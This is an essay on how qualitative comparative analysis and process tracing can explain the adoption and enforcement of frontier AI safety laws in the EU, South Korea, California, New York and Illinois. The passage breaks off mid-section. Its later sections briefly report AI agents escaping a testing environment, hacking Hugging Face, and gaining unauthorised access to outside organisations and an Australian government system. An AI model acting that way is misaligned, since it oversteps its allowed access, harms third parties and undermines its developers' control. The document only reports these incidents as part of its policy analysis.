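# Which combinations of conditions make national AI safety regulation effective, and what a few cases can show

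## The question, the methods and the basic terms

A frontier AI safety rule is a legal duty on frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. It is meant to reduce the risk of severe or catastrophic harm. For example, it may require a company to publish its plan for managing such risks or to report serious incidents to a public authority. Few jurisdictions have such a rule. California, New York and Illinois have enacted theirs, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute. The European Union has put similar duties into its AI Act.

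Social scientists have two well-developed methods for studying so few cases. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) compares cases to find which conditions occur together with an outcome. Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single case against evidence of how events unfolded. It is less clear how much a government can learn about AI law from either method.

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. They include the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. Two weeks later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international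 standards before introducing its own AI law. If ministers decided to legislate first, what would have to be in place for a rule to pass, for an authority to enforce it and for developers to obey it?

There are few cases with which to answer these questions. If each attempt by a jurisdiction to adopt a frontier AI safety rule counts as one episode, whether or not it succeeded, there have been about a dozen episodes. Including all kinds of national AI regulation does not help much. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists thirteen jurisdictions and compares eight of them, chosen to differ in technical capacity and form of government. This is a sensible way to try out a framework, but a sample chosen this way cannot show how common any pattern is.

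### Adoption, enforcement and effect

The question of whether a rule "works" combines three outcomes that may have different causes. Adoption means that the rule becomes law. Enforcement is what a public authority does with the powers the law gives it. Effect is a change in developers' conduct that would not have happened without the rule.

In the European Union, the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The AI Office, the Commission's body for these duties, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic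 over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Even then, it was doubtful whether the AI Act covered models that escape from a testing environment, as Euronews pointed out in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

California shows the same gap, though less obviously. Its law, Senate Bill 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and makes government bodies responsible for checking. A year after the bill passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) were still advising the state in *Trust but Verify* on which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. These decisions affect whether the law will have any effect, and a study that stopped at the date of signature would miss them.

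A regulation's effect is harder to see than its adoption or enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the recent incidents. The answers should be informative, but they will describe responses to the incidents, and a developer that tightened its containment after an embarrassing break-in might have done so without the AI Act. Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and want the Union to build the capacity to verify them. Without such checks, a regulator may not know what providers did, let alone what caused them to do it.

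Another reason to keep the outcomes apart is that the same condition may help with one and hurt another. Industry support, for example, could plausibly help a bill pass but limit it to duties that companies already met. Such a rule would count as a success for adoption, but it would require little enforcement and would not change what companies do. A rule may also have an effect before the authority has enforced it, if developers comply because they expect enforcement. Finally, an authority can enforce only rules that have been adopted, so a study of enforcement has fewer cases to work with than a study of adoption, and the political process has already selected those cases.

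### Necessary conditions and sufficient combinations

A condition, in this literature, is a feature of a case that may help to explain the outcome. The words "what must be in place" hide two different claims about conditions, and an ordinary reading lamp is enough to separate them. Say the lamp runs either from the mains or from a battery. A working bulb is a necessary condition for light, since without it the lamp never shines. It is not enough, however, because the lamp also needs current. A working bulb together with live mains is a sufficient combination: whenever both are present, there is light. A working bulb together with a charged battery is another. With a multiplication sign for "and" and a plus sign for "or", the lamp obeys

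light = bulb × (mains + battery).

In the language of sets, a condition is necessary if the set of cases with the outcome lies inside the set of cases with the condition. Researchers test this by collecting cases with the outcome and checking whether they all have the condition. A combination of conditions is sufficient if the set of cases with the combination lies inside the set of cases with the outcome. Researchers test this by collecting cases with the combination and checking whether they all have the outcome. A government that studies only jurisdictions that passed a rule can learn something about which conditions are necessary, but nothing about whether they are sufficient, because it has not looked for places that met them all and still did not pass the rule. Some necessary conditions are also useless to know, such as having a legislature, which the jurisdictions without the rule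 had too.

The lamp example also shows the three features of causation that Charles Ragin, the American sociologist who invented QCA, designed the method to handle. *Embracing Causal Complexity* (Misangyi et al., 2017) calls them conjunctural causation, equifinality and causal asymmetry.

Conjunctural causation means that conditions produce an outcome only in combination. For example, a lamp needs both mains current and a working bulb to light. *The Comparative Method* (Ragin 1987) distinguishes this from causes that each add their own share to the outcome. If a public scandal leads to a law only where a legislator already has a draft ready, it makes little sense to ask how much the scandal contributes on average.

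Equifinality means that several routes lead to the same outcome. Ragin illustrates it with the rise of regional ethnic parties. In some places, these parties might arise from ethnic inequality, a centralised government and the growing hold of multinational firms on the regional economy. In others, they might arise from ethnic equality, a decentralised government and the migration of the majority group into minority regions. Because ethnic inequality is part of the first combination and its absence is part of the second, a researcher who averaged over all the cases could easily conclude that it was irrelevant. No single condition in these combinations is necessary or sufficient for the outcome. Philosophers call such a condition an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

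Causal asymmetry is the least intuitive of these ideas. It means that the causes of an outcome "are not necessarily the reverse of the causes of its negation" (*Negative Case Selection*). The lamp lights if it has a good bulb and mains current, but cutting the mains need not make it dark, because the battery can also power it. It goes dark if the bulb is broken or both power supplies are lost. We can deduce these conditions for darkness from the conditions for light because we can inspect the lamp's wiring. We can't inspect a legislature in the same way, and researchers see only some of the possible combinations of conditions, so they need to analyse failure separately. For example, a governor's veto can kill a bill that had everything else in its favour, but it would be odd to infer that bills pass because governors don't veto them.

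### Where the methods come from and what they use

Ragin (2014), in *Introduction to the 2014 Edition*, traces QCA to his frustration with statistics. As a graduate student he admired Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, which explained the political paths of a few large countries by different combinations of earlier conditions. This kind of explanation did not fit the language of independent variables and their net effects. He and Daniel Chirot then studied the Romanian peasant revolt of 1907 and found that an interaction between peasant traditionalism and market forces in agriculture explained why its intensity varied from place to place. Ragin spent years trying to extend such models to combinations of four, five or six conditions, but the results were fragile. They depended on the scales of the variables and on how strongly the variables correlated, and researchers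 could often choose which interaction to report. He eventually returned to books on Boolean algebra, set theory and switching circuits that he had read as an adolescent, and published the method in 1987.

In QCA, the researcher scores each case on the outcome and on a handful of conditions. The original version scores these as present or absent, and a later one allows degrees in between. Cases with the same profile go into the same row of a truth table, which has one row for every possible combination of conditions. If cases in the same row have different outcomes, the researcher goes back to them to look for a condition that the table left out. The researcher then uses Boolean algebra to shorten the list of rows that lead to the outcome. The comparison across cases uses only the scores, so anything else the researcher knows about a case can affect the result only through the choice of conditions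 and the scoring.

Process tracing keeps detail that those scores leave out. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, which the researcher selects and analyses in the light of hypotheses. The evidence may include a memoir, a date or a vote count, and the number of items can differ between cases. Each item matters because it is more likely under one explanation than under a rival. Collier teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog does nothing on the night a racehorse disappears, which suggests, but does not prove, that the dog knew the thief. Similarly, if a clause on incident reporting first appears in a draft AI law a week after a much-publicised incident, that favours the explanation that the incident produced the clause. Finding the same wording in a draft from the year before would count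 against that explanation. Collier stresses the order of events and also plain description, since one cannot trace a change between two moments without an accurate picture of each. Such detailed evidence concerns one case, and another legislature may work differently.

### Why regression has little to offer

The standard tool for questions of this kind is regression, which estimates how much each condition adds to the outcome while holding the others constant. With ten episodes and four yes-or-no conditions, a simple linear regression has to estimate five numbers, one for each condition and a baseline, which leaves five degrees of freedom for judging the error. On the usual assumptions, the correlation between a condition and the outcome, after allowing for the other three, must exceed about 0.75 to pass the conventional 5 per cent test. Most influences in politics are weaker than that and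 would go undetected.

This simpler model assumes that each condition has the same effect whatever the others are. A regression that allows for conjunctural causation, in which conditions work in combination, needs a coefficient for each of the sixteen combinations of four conditions, and ten observations are too few to determine sixteen coefficients.

The two methods also measure different things. Ragin notes that correlation is symmetric, meaning that it tests both whether the outcome goes with the condition and whether the absence of one goes with the absence of the other. Suppose that three of the ten episodes followed a serious incident and all three ended in a law, while four of the other seven also ended in a law. The claim that an incident is sufficient for adoption then has no exceptions. Yet the correlation is only 0.43, below the 0.63 that a significance test on ten cases would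 require, because the four laws without an incident lower it. Those four laws suggest another route to adoption, but they are not evidence against sufficiency.

This is a fair point for QCA, but the example also shows a weakness. Seven of the ten episodes ended in a law, so three episodes picked at random would all have ended in one 29 per cent of the time. Critics of small samples have long objected that a perfect pattern in so few cases may be luck, and using a different algebra does not solve that problem.

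### From cases to an answer

Neither comparing cases nor studying one episode closely is enough by itself, so the inference needs several steps, and a mistake in an early step carries over into the later ones.

The researcher first chooses the cases. Ragin warns against including cases that were never candidates for the outcome. A country whose parliament has never considered a rule on frontier AI will score low on most conditions and lack the outcome, so it seems to confirm almost any theory. The researcher must then define the outcome, which could be adoption, enforcement or effect, and decide what counts as an instance of it. After that, the researcher selects the conditions, keeping them few enough for the number of cases to support.

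The next step is to compare cases, but a small number of them may not show which conditions matter. Ragin first imagines an experiment with three treatments and eight groups, one for each combination, in which comparing the groups reveals the causes. He then turns to an invented data set, typical of historical data, with six regions and four possible causes of peasant revolt. Four regions rebelled, each with exactly two of the causes and no two with the same pair. Another region had all four causes but did not rebel, which contradicts the apparent pattern that any two are enough. Every region differs from every other on at least two causes, so no comparison isolates a single one, and ten of the sixteen possible combinations never occur. Ragin concludes that it would be unwise to draw any strong conclusion. A dozen episodes of AI lawmaking, compared on four conditions, would cover at most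 twelve of the sixteen combinations, and fewer if some episodes have the same combination.

The last step is to check individual cases for evidence that the combination of conditions produced the outcome. Schneider and Rohlfing (2014) observe that each row of a truth table amounts to a claim of sufficiency, which can be checked against a case in that row. If an incident and a ready draft together produced a law, the case should contain evidence that the incident set the draft in motion. Schneider and Rohlfing found that most QCA studies still lacked clear guidance on how to combine this within-case analysis with the cross-case comparison. Because there are so few episodes of AI regulation, the findings depend heavily on how the two are combined.

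## Which jurisdictions have adopted frontier AI safety rules

By early December 2026, five jurisdictions had enacted frontier AI safety rules: the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers currently have duties only under the other three. Several other governments have promised or drafted rules but not enacted them, and it is harder to decide which of them to include in the comparison.

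### The European Union and South Korea

The EU's rule is a chapter of its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against intruders. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This total, called training compute, is a rough measure of a model's capability. The AI Office can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

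These duties are broad. Legislators left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and harm to a person's health within fifteen. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless its model resembles one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

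South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it deals with other matters, such as support for the industry, the labelling of AI output and "high-impact" uses like health care and hiring, but one article covers systems with very high training compute. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds further tests of how advanced and how risky the system is. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. South Korea therefore counts as an adopter if the definition requires only a binding duty, but not if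 it also requires a penalty that a large company would notice.

### Three American states

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date it takes effect. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

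The statute covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a biological or other mass-casualty weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control.

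A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages these risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation, but a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without facing this penalty. Failing to follow one's own framework is a violation, so a large developer that commits to more in its framework can be penalized for more.

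New York's law changed substantially before it took its final form. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California. According to CSIS, the final text omits the original bill's requirements for third-party evaluation and protections for whistleblowers. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines go up to $1 million, and to $3 million for repeat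 violations. A new state office called DIGIT will oversee the companies, which have until 1 January 2027 to register. Case studies of the RAISE Act should specify which version they use, because the June 2025 bill and the March 2026 law would score differently on almost any measure of strictness.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It adds a requirement that large developers pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a first among the states. The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The Attorney General enforces the law, and the maximum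 fines are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois.

AEI groups the three state laws together around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says they appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". If so, they are not three independent cases.

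### How far the five laws are alike

It isn't clear from outside which companies the thresholds cover. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On that count, the EU's rule would cover about eighteen models and California's would cover only three, all from OpenAI or xAI. Yet Chip Dispatch names Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. This may be because outsiders see only part of the compute. SB 53 counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, and it applies to a company as soon as the company starts training a large enough model.

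The penalties differ even more. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue per violation in California and about 0.004 per cent in South Korea. In the EU, it would be at least 3 per cent. Because the American and Korean maximums are fixed sums, they become a smaller share of revenue as a company grows.

Finally, the EU covers more kinds of harm. The American laws deal with weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and loss of control, while CSIS notes that the European Code adds risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. A study that scores all five as "adopted" ignores these differences. This is reasonable for studying why legislatures act, but much less so for studying whether developers behave differently afterwards.

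### Attempts that failed or stayed voluntary

The most instructive failed bill is California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. Developers would have needed the ability to shut their models down completely, and companies that rented out computing clusters would have had to know who their customers were. The Carnegie Endowment counts the liability provisions among the bill's most controversial. Experts whom CSIS consulted said that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

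A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both went to the same governor in the state where most of the companies are based, so many of the usual explanations for why a law passes apply equally to both. The differences include the bills' content and a report on frontier AI, which the governor commissioned after the veto and received before signing SB 53.

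Canada's broader attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was part of a bill that the government introduced in June 2022, and it dealt mainly with "high-impact" systems. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose AI. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It is debatable whether this was an attempt at a frontier AI safety rule, because the general-purpose duties were only proposed amendments to a bill that mainly addressed other systems.

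Britain's Parliament has had no frontier AI bill to vote on. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea more cautiously. More than two years later, the government wants to agree on international standards before it legislates. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers give it access voluntarily.

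Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets up a national strategy and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and issue guidance. Companies have a general duty to cooperate, but the act has no penalties. Japan therefore has an AI law but no frontier AI safety rule, and a data set that counted AI laws by their titles would misclassify it as having one.

### The US federal government

The US federal government has no frontier AI safety rule, and it has spent much of the past two years trying to stop the states from having their own. Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans then tried to add a similar block to the annual defence bill but dropped it, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*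 reports.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to prevent states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States were nevertheless regulating AI more six months after the order, as Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found. Illinois enacted its law a few weeks later.

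The more recent federal bills would replace state laws with federal duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could displace all three state frontier laws. On 23 July the two representatives introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Obernolte's office, 2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under one national standard, with heavier duties for larger developers.

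Senate negotiators discussed a stronger bill. It would have required companies to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the block in federal court (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This bill too would have overridden state AI laws. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

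The executive branch has also acted on frontier models without a new statute. CSIS reports that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. The same month, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That directive was binding and concerned security, but it covered particular models and did not impose a standing duty on developers, so it does not count as a frontier AI safety rule here. A broader definition would make the federal government an adopter of sorts.

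The override attempts should also not be counted as failed attempts at regulation. The 2025 moratorium would have removed rules without adding any, so its defeat shows nothing about why safety rules fail. The FRONTIER Act would add a case of adoption if it passed, but it could remove the three state cases. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The three states have partly prepared for preemption. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that all three laws let companies meet some state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard.

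### China

China adopted binding rules for AI developers earlier than most countries, but they mainly govern content. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for unlawful output and require them to uphold "core socialist values". Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Another rule, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated material.

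China addresses severe AI risks mostly in guidance. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 comes closer to a frontier safety rule because it commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it does not spell out duties for developers of the most capable models.

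Under the definition used here, China is not an adopter, though one could argue that it is. Its security assessment before launch gives officials power over developers that no American state has, and they could use it to ask about biological weapons as easily as about political speech. The published rules do not show whether they do this in practice. A careful researcher would therefore run the comparison twice, counting China as an adopter once and as a non-adopter once, and give little weight to any result that changed.

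### Which non-adopters to compare

Studying only the five adopters would not show which conditions led to adoption, because countries without rules may share those conditions. Barbara Geddes described this problem in her 1990 article *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars of development had looked at a few fast-growing economies, including Taiwan and South Korea, noticed that their governments repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes compared developing countries more generally, the relationship largely disappeared, because many countries left out of the earlier studies had repressed labour and grown slowly.

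Wiener's persistence, one-party control of the legislature and the companies' presence in the state do not by themselves explain SB 53, because all three were also there in 2024, when SB 1047 failed. Someone who studied only SB 53 might make the same mistake and attribute the law to them.

CSIS examines failures as well as successes and concludes that the heaviest approaches failed while more modest ones became law. The cases so far fit the claim that modest duties are necessary for adoption in an American state, though the evidence is a single vetoed bill and the clauses that lawmakers cut from others. The claim that modest duties are sufficient is much weaker. Massachusetts's S. 2630 is about as light as California's law, but it had not passed when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. Illinois, meanwhile, enacted the audits that California and New York had dropped. *Newsom pitches California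 AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Newsom himself proposed mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut AI systems down. Five months earlier, CSIS had described the shutdown requirement as an idea that had lost support.

A study needs non-adopters, but not every place without a rule is informative. In their 2004 article *The Possibility Principle*, James Mahoney and Gary Goertz proposed that a negative case is relevant only if the outcome was possible there. Their first rule includes a case if at least one of the theory's conditions favours the outcome. Their second rule overrides the first and excludes any case with a feature already known to prevent the outcome.

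Chicago is an example of an excluded case. It is a large city with an active council that might well want to regulate AI, but SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state. Because Chicago cannot adopt a frontier AI safety rule, we can learn nothing from its not having one.

Britain clearly belongs among the cases. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the governing party promised a rule and has a large majority in the House of Commons, a parliamentary committee is pressing for a rule, and nothing in the constitution prevents one. Britain is one of the most valuable negative cases because several conditions that look helpful were present and no rule followed.

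A small country with no frontier developer and no AI bill is not a relevant case if nothing in it favours adoption: no promise, no incident, no legislator with a draft and no public demand. If one of these appeared, the country would become relevant even without a developer, because a jurisdiction can regulate companies that merely sell to its residents. Illinois is a relevant case although none of the leading developers is based there, and Chip Dispatch reports that Australia is planning a regulator with binding rules for frontier labs after an OpenAI agent breached a government system there. A country can also be relevant without a bill, as Britain is.

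An invented example shows how much such countries can distort a correlation. Suppose that all five adopters had held parliamentary hearings on frontier AI, and so had four of five relevant non-adopters. We would then learn little from hearings, and their correlation with adoption would be only 0.33. Adding forty countries that had neither hearings nor a rule would raise the correlation to 0.71, although we would have learned nothing more about what hearings do. The test for a sufficient condition avoids this particular problem because it looks only at the places that held hearings. Five of those nine adopted a rule, with or without the forty.

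A weakness of the possibility principle is that its first rule requires researchers to already have a list of conditions that might matter, and a long list will let in almost any country. Someone who counts membership of an international AI summit as a favourable condition would have to include dozens of governments that never considered legislating. The choice of cases therefore depends on the choice of conditions, and researchers should report both before any results.

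Mahoney and Goertz wrote largely about historical outcomes such as revolutions, whose endings are usually known, but several of the episodes here are still open. It would be wrong to count Congress as a failure in December 2026, when it has until 3 January to act, and Britain may still legislate after 2027. The table below separates such episodes from those that have ended. Excluding China, it contains five adoptions, one law without binding duties (Japan's) and only two clear failures, one of which (Canada's) is arguably not about frontier AI.

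| Episode | Outcome by December 2026 | Models or companies covered | Largest fine | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | Adopted; duties since August 2025 | Above 10^25 operations, or designated | 3% of turnover or €15 million | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Adopted; in force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations, with further tests | 30 million won | Ministry of Science and ICT |
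| California, SB 53 | Adopted; in force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | $1 million per violation | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | Adopted; in force from January 2027 | Largely as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | DIGIT |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Adopted; in force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Largely as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General |
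| California, SB 1047 | Failed; vetoed September 2024 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | None in force | None |
| Canada, AI and Data Act | Failed; lapsed January 2025 | High-impact systems; general-purpose AI in proposed amendments | None in force | None |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | No binding rule; voluntary cooperation | AI companies in general | None | National government |
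| United Kingdom | Open; promised in 2024, no bill | Developers of the most powerful models | None | None; the AI Security Institute tests models voluntarily |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act and Senate talks | Open until 3 January 2027 | Largest developers and most advanced models | Not settled | Not settled |
| Michigan, H.B. 4668, and Massachusetts, S. 2630 | Open when CSIS reported in June 2026 | Michigan by compute cost; Massachusetts as in California | Not in force | None yet |
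| Australia | Open; regulator planned | Frontier labs | Not settled | Planned safety regulator |
| China | Contested; binding rules mainly on content | Providers of public generative AI services | Varies by law | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |

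## How enforcement and effect can be measured

The five jurisdictions with a frontier AI safety rule are at very different stages of applying it, which a single yes-or-no score for "enforced" or "effective" would hide. It is more useful to divide the outcome into six steps and look for separate evidence of each. The table shows how far each jurisdiction had got by early December 2026.

| Outcome | What would count as evidence | Who has reached it |
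|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | A date from which developers have legal duties | EU, South Korea, California; New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027 |
| Regulator staffed | A budget, technical staff and working channels for reports | EU and New York in part; unclear elsewhere |
| Information demanded | A formal request or subpoena under the rule | EU |
| Order or fine issued | A decision against a named company under the rule | None publicly known |
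| Developer conduct changed | A change in practice that the developer would not have made without the rule | Not established anywhere |
| Harm reduced | Fewer or smaller severe incidents than there would have been without the rule | Too early to measure |

The steps need not come in this order. New York set up an oversight office before its law took effect, and a developer may change its practices because it expects a regulator to ask about them. The law an authority used also matters, because a government can pursue a developer under a law other than its AI law, as California has done.

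### What a score of the documents measures

The text of a rule is the easiest thing to score. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, by Kaushik Prabhakar and five co-authors, scores official documents from China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It scores each jurisdiction's documents as a whole, including strategies and voluntary guidance, because looking only at a single well-known law can be misleading.

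The scorer assesses whether the portfolio governs serious risks, whether the responsible institutions could carry out its commitments, how much of an AI system's life it covers and what protection it gives to people affected. A separate part of the assessment covers public benefit and responsible innovation. For each criterion, the scorer picks a level from an ordered list of descriptions and cites the provision that justifies the choice. The scorer also records missing evidence, so a second researcher can check the result. A country gets no extra points for having more computing power or a larger economy.

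Prabhakar and his co-authors state that the framework "does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes". Its scores therefore help show whether a rule is in force and, to some extent, whether a regulator is ready to apply it. Their policy information runs to 15 August 2026, nine days before the EU's AI Office sent its first requests to developers. Those requests added to the enforcement record but left the text of the AI Act unchanged. The framework also treats the United States as one jurisdiction, so California, New York and Illinois have no separate scores.

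### The European Commission's first four months

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and he described the Act as "fully enforced" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). That description fit the Commission's powers, but the Commission had announced no order or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model, and none has become publicly known since.

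The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) provides some evidence of staffing. It lists a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. This doesn't show how many people at the AI Office can test a frontier model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

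The Commission has clearly demanded information. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Some coverage is dated 1 September, including Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers and saw the process first-hand, the requests went out on 24 August. The one-week difference hardly matters for a yes-or-no score, but it could matter to someone trying to establish whether a particular incident prompted the requests.

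The total of thirty companies also overstates how many were asked about severe risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, sent many questions about copyright at the same time. Only providers of models with systemic risk received the additional questions about their duties to evaluate and contain those models. A study of frontier safety should count only those providers.

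By October the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office wrote to the companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is better evidence of enforcement than a questionnaire to a whole industry, because the regulator had reviewed what the companies submitted and rejected it.

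### The OpenAI incident that SB 53 did not cover

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of California's law. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of the hacking abilities of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment, reached the public internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and described more than 17,000 automated actions, beginning with a malicious dataset that ran code on its systems. OpenAI did not say publicly that its own models were responsible until days later, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported.

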